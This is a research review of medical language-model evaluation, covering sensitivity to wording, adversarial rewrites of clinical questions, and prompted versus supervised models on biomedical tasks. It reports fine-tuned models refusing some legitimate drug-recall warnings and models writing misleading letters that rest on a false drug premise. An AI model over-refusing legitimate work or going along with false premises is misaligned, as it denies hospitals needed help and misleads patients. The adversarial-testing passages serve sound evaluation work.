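Accuracy did fall in a second experiment, where the models diagnosed 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases. When each case was presented as a single description, accuracy dropped by 7.7 points with the text in lowercase and 8.0 with it in uppercase. The average drop across all the changes was almost the same for single descriptions (7.5 points) as for conversations of several turns (7.6), although Gourabathina and colleagues write that conversation amplifies the problem. The difference from the first experiment probably comes from the cases and the task, not from the conversation.

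### Giving doctors both versions

Researchers can check whether a change is relevant by seeing whether it changes doctors' advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite cases, changing the patient's gender or tone. They recruited ten physicians and collected three opinions on each version, without showing any physician two versions of the same case. They treated the majority opinion on the original as the correct answer.

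The researchers then kept only the cases in which the majority opinion was the same for both versions. The last column of the table shows how accuracy changed on those cases.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Change after rewriting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
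| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |

The physicians' result is an unfair benchmark, because excluding every case in which their majority answer changed made a large fall in their accuracy almost impossible. The models' falls are more informative. Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o were about equally accurate on the original cases, but Qwen lost more than three times as many points when the wording changed. An unchanged majority answer doesn't prove that two versions of a case are equivalent, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, but the exclusion removes the most obvious cases in which the rewrite changed the medical content.

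Without this filter, the effect of tone looks much larger. GPT-4o was on average 10.9 points less accurate on colourful and hesitant messages than on the original cases, but the two groups contained different patients. Physicians were also less accurate on the rewritten messages; for tests and referrals, they scored 92.1% on the original cases and 84.5% on the colourful ones. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians recommended more self-management and fewer tests and other resources when a case had been summarised or turned into a conversation.

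The two studies led by Gourabathina differ on what goes wrong. The earlier one stresses patients who lose care they need, while the later one finds that models recommend too much care, often more so after a rewrite. Together they support the narrower conclusion that wording shifts the advice, but not in a consistent direction. All the models in both studies are now old.

### Remarks from friends and other cues

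A newer product, ChatGPT Health, was less sensitive to some of these details. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested this consumer service, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which then ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

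Comments such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" had a clear effect in borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% of those without. Each version was submitted only once, so the 3.3% roughly measures ordinary variation between responses combined with the effect of any other differences between versions. Comments had no significant effect in cases with a single correct level.

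The finding is real but not very alarming, because 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable. A small shift in a borderline case isn't necessarily a mistake, since a friend who has seen the patient may know something relevant.

The study found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care, but it was too small to rule one out. Its results are compatible with ChatGPT Health underestimating urgency for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than for white patients.

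In a more troubling case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions that described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results. Normal blood tests have no bearing on the risk of suicide, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The recommended urgency stayed the same, so the fault was in triggering the banner, not in the triage advice.

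The format of the test also affects the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of these failures occurred because the model had to answer with a single letter from A to D. In its test of five leading models on 17 scenarios, messages written the way patients write raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Forcing a single letter changes the task because it leaves no room for advice such as "go to hospital if this gets worse". Patients who type freely would get the better result.

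Cues have a much larger effect when software picks the most damaging one. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used AI agents to alter 415 clinical questions for 15 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent was given the model's first answer and chose the change most likely to overturn it. The researchers asked each version of a question five times and compared the most common answers, which removes much of the ordinary variation between repeated answers.

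Changing the patient's emotional tone, identity or language altered about 24% of answers in each case. Adding a sentence that appealed to authority, recent experience or a similar bias altered 81%. Some of these details can matter. A homeless patient may need a different follow-up plan, and a senior colleague's opinion is weak evidence, which counts for more when the questions deliberately leave out clinical detail. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how often the models were wrong to follow such cues. Translating a patient's words into Spanish or Chinese is more clearly an irrelevant change.

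### Changes that alter the task

Some common changes to exam questions alter more than the wording. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them, and those 68 questions became the test.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the paper's text and table differ on how much each lost. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions.

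That doesn't follow, because the altered question is harder. The original asks which option is best, and a model can answer it by recognising a good treatment. The altered question requires the model to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. No doctors took both versions, so it is unclear how many points a person would lose. The experiment still shows that many correct answers depended on seeing the right option, and that the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, depended on it less.

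Newer models seem to rely less on the answer options. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, removing all the options lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 90.7% to 88.9% and DeepSeek R1's from 86.4% to 80.9%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

The 94% failure rate comes from another part of Pan and colleagues' study, which used 100 MedQA questions that each model had answered correctly. An AI agent had up to five attempts to make the model fail, using six permitted kinds of change. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions.

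Three of the six changes alter the correct answer: replacing the right option with a statement that no option is correct, asking which treatment is *not* best, and inserting an impossible value that the model has to notice. Asking for the opposite produced the highest average failure rate, 60%. One of the other three adds more options, one adds a misleading suggestion, and one adds a story, for example about a relative's or a pet's illness. Only the story is plainly irrelevant. Doctors who checked samples of the altered questions judged 14% of those with added options invalid.

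Repeated attempts push the figure up further, because one wrong answer in five rounds counts as a failure. If a model had an independent 43% chance of failing in each round, it would fail at least once on

1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ = 94%

of the questions. The agent also learned from earlier rounds, so the real chances would not have been equal. The 94% describes how often a determined adversary can break a correct answer. A patient who rambles or mistypes would do so much less often.

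Pan and colleagues also rewrote 192 HealthBench conversations once each, trying to make a model violate a criterion it had just met. The six best models failed 76% of the time on average. This test is closer to normal use because the answers are open-ended and there is only one attempt, but the rewrites still included misleading suggestions and impossible values. Some of the failures might also have occurred if the model had answered the original conversation a second time.

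### Requests based on a false premise

A model can also fail because it goes along with a request that makes no sense. *When helpfulness backfires* (Shan Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The brand-name drug and the generic are the same drug, which the models could recognise when asked directly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, Llama-3-8B for 47 and Llama-3-70B for 29.

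This does not test robustness, because the false premise is central to the request. It is closer to Omar and colleagues' test with planted false details, but here the researchers had evidence that the models could recognize the premise as false. The premise is not strictly impossible, though, because a manufacturing fault could affect only the brand-name tablets.

The models did much better when the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall what they knew about the drugs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused 94% of the requests and explained why. Llama-3-70B refused 92% and GPT-4o-mini 62%. Llama-3-8B also refused much more often, but usually without giving the correct reason.

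Fine-tuning on 300 examples worked even better on cancer drugs that were not in the training data, raising GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 12% to 100% and Llama-3-8B's from 30% to 99%. But when given 20 legitimate requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini declined 5 and the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B declined 8. Shan Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, but such refusals could be a problem for a hospital that needs to warn patients about a recalled drug.

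## How prompted models compare with supervised classifiers

Supervised classifiers still beat prompted models at finding names in text and assigning fixed labels when they have enough labelled training examples. Prompted models are better at answering medical exam questions, and the strongest recent ones have slightly outperformed fine-tuned BERT models at predicting patient deaths from clinical notes. When good labels are scarce, prompted models often match or beat the classifiers.

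### Twelve datasets in the GPT-4 generation

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on 12 public datasets covering six tasks. Each prompt described the task and the required output, and included zero, one or five worked examples. They compared the results with the best scores that fine-tuned models had reached before large language models arrived. Most of these earlier models were BERT models, but the ones for summarising and simplifying text were versions of BART, a related model that can generate text.

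In the table, a disease or chemical name counts as found only if the model returns exactly the words the annotators marked. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a text shares, in the same order, with a reference text.

| Dataset | Measure | Supervised | GPT-4, five examples | LLaMA 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names (BC5CDR) | F1 | 0.950 | 0.798 | 0.915 |
| Disease names (NCBI Disease) | F1 | 0.909 | 0.639 | 0.868 |
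| Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | Macro-F1 | 0.734 | 0.376 | 0.461 |
| Drug–drug interactions (DDI2013) | Macro-F1 | 0.792 | 0.328 | 0.622 |
| Cancer topics (HoC) | Macro-F1 | 0.888 | 0.710 | 0.696 |
| COVID-19 topics (LitCovid) | Macro-F1 | 0.892 | 0.608 | 0.573 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | Accuracy | 0.420 | 0.765 | 0.446 |
| Questions on abstracts (PubMedQA) | Accuracy | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.804 |
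| Summaries of one article (PubMed) | ROUGE-L | 0.432 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| Summaries of several studies (MS^2) | ROUGE-L | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.093 |
| Plain-language reviews (Cochrane) | ROUGE-L | 0.448 | 0.247 | 0.236 |
| Plain-language abstracts (PLOS) | ROUGE-L | 0.437 | 0.241 | 0.258 |
| Average | | 0.654 | 0.486 | 0.513 |

The supervised models outperformed the prompted ones on 10 of the 12 datasets. The paper's text gives 0.51 as the best prompted average, but its results table lists that figure for LLaMA 2 after fine-tuning. The averages also combine three measures. On the first six datasets, where the task is to find names or assign labels, the supervised models averaged 0.861 and GPT-4 0.576.

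The best prompted model found 512 of 960 disease names exactly, while a fine-tuned BioBERT model found 863.

GPT-4 scored higher than the supervised model it was compared with on both MedQA and PubMedQA, but both results are weaker than they appear. The supervised model tested on MedQA was built for questions with four options and had to answer questions with five. On PubMedQA, GPT-4 led by 12 questions out of 500, and a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 scored higher than both models.

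The five examples were the same for every item. Chen and colleagues also tried picking the training examples most similar to each item, which raised GPT-4's score on COVID-19 topics to 0.706. The gain was large, but the score was still far below 0.892, and the method did not help with names or relations.

### Unusable answers

Some replies contained no usable label. Chen and colleagues counted the replies that were missing, inconsistent (in the wrong format) or hallucinated (off the task).

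Nearly all of the hallucinated and inconsistent replies came from LLaMA 2 when it was prompted without examples. On cancer topics, 102 of its 315 replies (32%) were hallucinated and 69 (22%) were inconsistent. On chemical–protein relations, 506 of 16,943 (3%) were hallucinated and 2,376 (14%) were inconsistent. On MedQA, 402 of 1,273 (32%) were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 had a few inconsistent or missing replies. GPT-4 had none on cancer topics or chemical–protein relations and a few missing answers on MedQA.

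One worked example in the prompt often stopped models from giving hallucinated or inconsistent replies. On cancer topics, it cut LLaMA 2's hallucinated replies from 102 to zero and its inconsistent replies from 69 to 23. The study found no replies of either kind after fine-tuning.

Bad formatting doesn't explain GPT-4's low scores, because the researchers gave credit for badly formatted answers when they could tell what the model meant. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored only 0.325 on chemical–protein relations even though every reply was in the right format, so it was choosing the wrong labels.

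### Summaries that doctors preferred

Four of the ten supervised wins depend on ROUGE-L, which measures summary quality poorly. Two resident doctors rated 50 summaries of PubMed articles from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| | Fine-tuned BART | GPT-4, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.76 | 4.83 |
| Completeness | 4.02 | 3.57 |
| Readability | 4.05 | 4.73 |

GPT-4's summaries were about as accurate as BART's and much easier to read, although its ROUGE-L score was little more than half as high. BART had trained on thousands of articles with their abstracts, so it had learned the style that scores well on ROUGE-L. However, BART's summaries also included more of the key information, which is a real advantage.

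### GPT-5 on the same tasks

Hou and colleagues extended this comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5, reusing Chen and colleagues' supervised scores. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and Zhang, 2025), an earlier version of their work, gives more of the individual results. The table covers the four labelling datasets on which the measures clearly match. Each prompt included five examples.

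| Dataset | Supervised | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Share of GPT-4's gap that GPT-5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | 0.950 | 0.798 | 0.874 | 50% |
| Disease names | 0.909 | 0.639 | 0.691 | 19% |
| Cancer topics | 0.888 | 0.710 | 0.770 | 34% |
| COVID-19 topics | 0.892 | 0.608 | 0.661 | 19% |

This is slow progress between two models released more than two years apart. Over the same period, accuracy on MedQA rose from 76.5% to 95.6%. The supervised scores also predate GPT-4, so a newer supervised model might widen the gap again. Neither version covers OpenAI's later models.

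GPT-5 seems to have improved far more at relation extraction. It scored 0.616 on chemical–protein relations and 0.786 on drug interactions, compared with 0.376 and 0.328 for GPT-4. Its drug-interaction score would nearly match the supervised model's 0.792. But the 2025 version calls the measure micro-F1 in its text and macro-F1 in its table, and the 2026 version repeats the scores as macro-F1. The two measures can differ widely if most drug pairs have no interaction. If the scores are micro-F1, they can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' figures, so it isn't safe to conclude that GPT-5 has caught up with the supervised model.

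Another comparison is almost certainly wrong. Both versions give GPT-4 a ROUGE-L score of 0.486 for simplifying PLOS abstracts, which makes GPT-5's 0.221 look like a steep fall. In Chen and colleagues' table, GPT-4 scores 0.241 on that task, and 0.486 is its average across all 12 datasets. The mistake probably also explains why the 2025 version gives GPT-4 an overall average of 0.506. GPT-5 averaged 0.557, so it improved on GPT-4 by about 0.07 rather than 0.05.

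GPT-5 did not improve on every set of questions. On PubMedQA, it scored 72.4% with five examples in the prompt, slightly below both GPT-4 and the supervised model.

### What faulty answer keys do to the gap

In Hou and colleagues' audit of faulty answer keys, two pairs of experts each reviewed 99 questions that a model had answered incorrectly according to the key. In one case, the key's answer was "starvation-induced liver enzyme elevation", which is a test result, while GPT-5 named the underlying liver injury.

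Correcting those answer keys would probably raise prompted models' scores on medical questions, where these models already lead. It would not change the gap in extraction or classification, because the experts reviewed only question-answering datasets.

The labels for disease names may also contain mistakes, but random mistakes can't explain a gap of 22 points. Since no classifier can learn to predict random mistakes, the supervised model's F1 score of 0.909 implies that at most about a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, and those would lower both models' scores similarly. Annotators' consistent habits could contribute to the gap, because a classifier can learn them.

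### Choosing articles for a review

Researchers writing a systematic review must read thousands of abstracts to decide which articles might belong in it. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tested models on this task using 15 reviews of drug classes. Each review had 284 to 2,745 abstracts, of which experts had kept 2% to 35%.

The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how precise a model remains as it finds more of the relevant articles. A random ranking would score about 0.19 on average here. The prompted models saw three labelled examples with each abstract.

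| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random forest, tuned | 0.556 |
| SciDeBERTa-v2, fine-tuned | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.485 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, prompted | 0.439 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 0.335 |

Random forests and naive Bayes are much older methods, and in this study they used only counts of the words in each abstract. The tuned random forest beat every prompted model on average, though Llama 3.1 8B came close to the simpler baselines.

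The prompted models also needed more than three labelled abstracts, because software searched the whole training set for the three most similar to each test abstract. The examples chosen over the full test included about 80% of the training set. With three random examples, the four open models averaged 0.357, about the same as with none. A team that had labelled only a few abstracts could therefore expect much worse results than those in the table.

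Proboszcz and Cichosz tested only small and mid-size models, so their study doesn't show how a leading model would do.

### Sorting patients' messages

Prompted models scored higher than supervised classifiers in a study of patient messages, but the classifiers had poor training data. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested both on sorting messages from a public website into four levels of urgency: self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician, and emergency care. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with 12 examples, reached a macro-F1 of 0.475 on 300 test messages, compared with 0.378 for BioBERT, the best supervised model. The two models' 95% confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

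BioBERT was trained on 700 messages labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody corrected those labels. Two researchers reviewed Sonnet's labels for the test messages and changed 38% of them, but no clinician checked the test labels. If the training labels were equally unreliable, about 38% of them were wrong. The test may also have favoured Haiku, because Sonnet, a model from the same family, assigned the 62% of test labels that the researchers left unchanged.

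The study therefore supports prompting over training on uncorrected labels. It provides little evidence of how well BioBERT would perform if trained on 700 labels from triage nurses.

The difference was largest for emergencies, of which BioBERT recognised 27% and Haiku 65%. None of the four best prompted models rated an emergency as needing only self-care or a routine visit, whereas BioBERT did so for about 30% of them. These rates are uncertain because the test included only 26 emergencies.

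### Predicting outcomes from structured records

Hospitals also use classifiers to predict what will happen to a patient. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for data in tables. The models had to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient in Boston would move to intensive care within 24 hours.

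The researchers used two measures. AUROC is the chance that a patient who had the outcome received a higher risk estimate than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score checks the probabilities themselves. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then for N patients

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and giving every patient a 50% chance would score 0.25.

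| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five example patients | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

For predicting discharge, GPT-4's probabilities were about as useful as assigning every patient a 50% chance. GPT-3.5's Brier score for intensive care looks good, but a model can achieve that by giving nearly everyone a low risk of a rare event. Its AUROC shows that it could barely distinguish patients who had the event from those who did not.

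The discharge task favoured the tree models, because Brown and colleagues chose 15 of its variables from the hospital software's activity logs after they had worked well in an earlier tree model. A language model has little basis for interpreting such log entries about a patient at Vanderbilt. But the tree models' lead was even larger on the intensive care task, which used more familiar information such as age, vital signs and previous hospital stays.

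### Newer models and clinical notes

More recent models do better, especially with written notes. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative models with 5 BERT-style models and 11 conventional ones. In predicting death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 reached 0.898, both given no examples. GatorTron, a clinical BERT-style model fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.880.

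DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode led GatorTron by less than half a point on this task, so Zhu and colleagues' claim that leading models now "decisively outperform" fine-tuned BERT models on notes is too strong here. But even a narrow lead is notable for models with no task-specific training, because GatorTron's original training data included notes from the same hospital database.

Prompted models scored even higher on discharge summaries, with an AUROC of 0.979 for identifying patients who had died. A summary of the whole stay may mention the death, and the researchers treat this task as document classification, not prediction. OpenAI's o3-mini also outperformed GatorTron at predicting readmission within 30 days from the same summaries, with an AUROC of 0.876, but five clinicians gave its explanations an average of only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety.

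With structured records, by contrast, trained models scored higher than prompted ones. AdaCare, a model designed for such data and trained on the full dataset, reached 0.943 for predicting deaths, compared with 0.860 for GPT-4o with examples in its prompt. For predicting readmission, the best trained model reached 0.825 and GPT-5 reached 0.657.

Cutting the training data to ten examples lowered AdaCare's score for predicting deaths to 0.800, below GPT-4o's. But on a second, apparently easier dataset, a conventional model reached 0.994 with ten examples. A hospital with few past cases therefore can't assume that a prompted model will outperform a conventional one.

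Giving a model more information sometimes lowered its score. GPT-5 scored 0.976 for identifying deaths from discharge summaries alone, but 0.920 when the prompt also included the structured record.

### What labelling and running the models cost

Prompted models have become much cheaper to run. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 with five examples cost about $10 per 100 abstracts, or $10,000 for 100,000. GPT-3.5 cost about $0.16 per 100. Hou and colleagues list GPT-5's price for large batches as $0.625 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At 3,000 input tokens per abstract, including examples, and 300 output tokens, labeling 100,000 abstracts with GPT-5 would cost about $340, or more if the model used long reasoning.

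Hou and colleagues report a far lower cost of $0.0019 per 1,000 items, but this must be wrong, because it would pay for only about three input tokens per item at the prices they give. Their estimates for answering questions are more plausible, at $0.72 per 100 questions for GPT-5 and $1.06 for GPT-4o.

A classifier costs very little to run. Zhou and Li fine-tuned BioBERT on one modest graphics processor, whereas Chen and colleagues used eight high-end ones to fine-tune LLaMA 2. Labelling usually accounts for most of a classifier's cost, but none of these studies reported that cost. Chen and colleagues' two topic datasets had 1,108 training abstracts for cancer and 24,960 for COVID-19. If an annotator earned $60 an hour and took three minutes per abstract, labelling would cost about $3,300 for the cancer set and $75,000 for the COVID-19 set. A second annotator would double these amounts.

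On those assumptions, even the smaller set of labels would cost as much as running GPT-5 on about a million abstracts. Hou and colleagues prefer BERT models for high-volume work partly because of cost, but many projects would never process that many abstracts. Accuracy is now a better reason than cost to train a classifier. A hospital that chooses a prompted model still needs a few hundred reliable labels to measure how often the model is wrong.

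Predicting outcomes usually requires no manual labeling, because the record shows whether a patient died or came back, but it can be hard to find enough cases. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, put the usual requirement at hundreds or thousands of patients, which is hard to meet for a rare disease. Rare events pose the same problem in common conditions. According to *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (2026), 1–2% of patients discharged from an emergency department later return and need admission. Collecting 100 such cases would take 5,000 to 10,000 visits.

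### Which model suits which task

A supervised model is better for extracting names and relations wherever a good training set exists. GPT-5 is close enough on chemical names that a small project might accept the difference, but it misses too many disease names to build a reliable database unless someone checks its output.

Supervised models also do better at topic labelling and article screening, by a wide margin on Chen and colleagues' datasets and a narrow one in Proboszcz and Cichosz's study. A prompted model makes more sense when the categories are new or likely to change, because rewriting an instruction can take minutes, while relabelling a training set may take weeks.

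A hospital with thousands of past cases should train its own model to predict outcomes from tables of measurements. The case for reconsidering older advice is clearest for clinical notes, where a prompted model can now match or beat a fine-tuned BERT model without training on the task.

Prompted models are also the natural choice for open-ended questions and for summaries that people will read. For patient messages, the evidence doesn't yet favour either approach. A model that misses a third of emergencies shouldn't sort messages without a clinician.

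## Why prompting falls short of training on labelled examples

Prompted models seem to do worse than supervised classifiers mostly because a short prompt leaves out information that labelled examples contain: which terms count, where a name begins and ends, and which label to use in doubtful cases. Having to write answers as text is a much smaller handicap, since a generative model fine-tuned on the same examples as a BERT model usually does as well or better.

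### Rules that a model has to guess

Annotators follow rules specific to their dataset. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) reproduces some of the rules behind NCBI Disease, a dataset on which GPT-5 performs much worse than the supervised model. Annotators had to mark "cancer" and "tumor" but skip other general terms such as "disease" and "syndrome", a rule that a model could not infer from medical knowledge alone.

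Annotation rules sometimes conflict with ordinary usage. Xi, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, asked GPT-4o to find symptoms in articles about rare diseases. Their prompt defined symptoms as subjective experiences "such as pain, fatigue, or nausea", but the annotators often treated fatigue and nausea as out of scope, so the model lost points for following its instructions. GPT-4o's F1 score for symptoms was 0.23 without examples in the prompt and no better with them. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, reached 0.61 after fine-tuning on the dataset, close to the 0.65 of a supervised BERT model.

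Mraz, Curk and Zupan (2026), in *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, tested whether describing the labels in a prompt is enough. They gave four mid-size open models 400 abstracts in which annotators had marked the genes, diseases, chemicals and variants, and asked how these were related. The prompt described each type of relation, based on the annotators' guidelines, and gave examples of each. The best micro-F1 from prompting was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for PubMedBERT. Prompting did better on macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, with a best score of 0.45 compared with PubMedBERT's 0.38.

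The table compares PubMedBERT with Gemma 4 31B, which listed all the relations in an abstract in one answer.

| Relation | Cases | Gemma 4 31B, prompted | PubMedBERT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 2,759 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Positive correlation | 1,751 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Negative correlation | 1,192 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Joint treatment | 172 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Binding | 136 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Comparison | 13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
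| Conversion | 13 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

"Association" is a catch-all label for relations with no clear mechanism, and it covers 46% of the cases. Gemma often chose a more specific label instead. "Association" accounts for much of Gemma's deficit in micro-F1, but Gemma also trailed on positive and negative correlations, which make up nearly half the cases.

Gemma's lead in macro-F1 is fragile because it depends on the 13 conversions, none of which PubMedBERT labelled correctly. Across the other six labels, PubMedBERT has an average F1 of 0.54 and Gemma 0.49.

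One abstract shows why the catch-all label, "association", is so hard to predict. According to the abstract, the non-coding RNA SNHG15 binds to another non-coding RNA, miR-18a, and silencing SNHG15 raises the level of the protein CXCL13. Someone who had read only the definitions would probably label SNHG15 and miR-18a "binding", and SNHG15 and CXCL13 "negative correlation". Both answers would count as wrong, because the annotators labelled all the pairs "association".

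Mraz and colleagues argue that the specific labels are defensible and that the true gap may be smaller than the scores suggest. But the annotators may have had a reason for caution. The same abstract reports that SNHG15 and CXCL13 were both overexpressed, which suggests that they rise together. PubMedBERT was trained on many such decisions and could learn how readily these annotators defaulted to "association".

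### Names that are almost right

Most tests of name-finding require an exact match. If the gold label is "type 2 diabetes mellitus" and the model extracts "diabetes", this counts as two mistakes. "Diabetes" is a false positive because the annotators did not mark that word on its own, and the full label is a false negative because the model did not return it.

A near miss can therefore cost more than returning nothing. Suppose a report contains ten disease names:

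| Model's output | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten names exactly right | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Seven exactly right, three left out | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Seven exactly right, three cut short | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |

The output with shortened names would be more useful to most readers than the one with missing names, but it scores lower.

Boundary errors are common. In Xi and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4o, they made up 20% of the outcomes for rare diseases and 31% for signs, which are findings a doctor can observe. They can also account for nearly all of the gap between two models. *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (2025) compared fine-tuned generative models with BERT-style ones. On Reddit posts, the generative models led by eight points with exact matching but by only one when partial matches counted.

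Trained models still make boundary errors. Peng, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* that boundary errors were the most common mistake in extracting clinical terms even after fine-tuning, as when a model returned "severe headache" for "headache". In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), 65% of a fine-tuned model's errors on one dataset involved misplaced boundaries, and some of these also had the wrong label. About half of the boundary errors were within two tokens of the correct position.

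Prompted models also do worse than fine-tuned ones on classification tasks, which don't require finding boundaries in the text. *MedPT* (2025) sorted medical questions in Brazilian Portuguese into 20 classes. Prompting reached an F1 of 0.60 without examples and 0.73 with three, while a fine-tuned model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.94.

### The form and length of the answer

A generative model has to write out every name with its label, so it can lose points by breaking the required format or running out of space.

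*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems on published case reports. The dataset has 113 categories, some of which separate the patient's findings from other people's, or findings that are present from those that are absent. The test sentences had about 30 labelled terms each. The study compared nine open models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, to two BERT models trained on 1,672 sentences.

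When prompted without examples, the best of the nine models, MedGemma-27B, had an F1 of 0.337, compared with 0.836 and 0.841 for the BERT models. These scores count partial matches as correct if the label is right. With exact matching, MedGemma scored 0.218 and the BERT models 0.764 and 0.803, so misplaced boundaries explain little of the gap between MedGemma and the BERT models.

Bad formatting explains even less of the shortfall. The researchers used software that allowed only valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and only labels on the list. For seven of the nine models, this changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. The other two models reason in text before answering, and the restriction also applied to their reasoning. One of them fell from 0.150 to zero. When it could reason freely and only its final answer had to be valid JSON, it scored 0.172.

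The length limit mattered much more, at least for fine-tuned models. With a limit of 900 tokens, the eight fine-tuned models with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 0.817 and 0.830, slightly below the BERT models. About a fifth of the sentences hit the limit, but these contained half of the labelled terms. With limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same models scored between 0.882 and 0.914 and beat both BERT models.

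Without training on labelled examples, MedGemma listed about 18 terms per sentence instead of 30, and more than half of them were wrong. The limit of 3,072 tokens does not explain this poor result, because only two of its 433 answers reached it.

How a prompt divides the task can also change which errors models make. When Mraz and colleagues asked about one pair of terms at a time, the models found more true relations but also reported more false ones, often by treating an indirect link as a direct one. Asking for all the relations at once had the opposite effect, and the two approaches had similar overall F1 scores.

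### The same models after training

Han and colleagues' most useful comparison is between the same models before and after fine-tuning. The table gives F1 scores that count partial matches as correct. For the fine-tuned versions, it gives the scores obtained with the larger output limits.

| Model | Prompted, no examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.273 | 0.914 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.337 | 0.908 |
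| Gemma 3 27B | 0.319 | 0.907 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | 0.038 | 0.882 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 1.8B | 0.017 | 0.833 |

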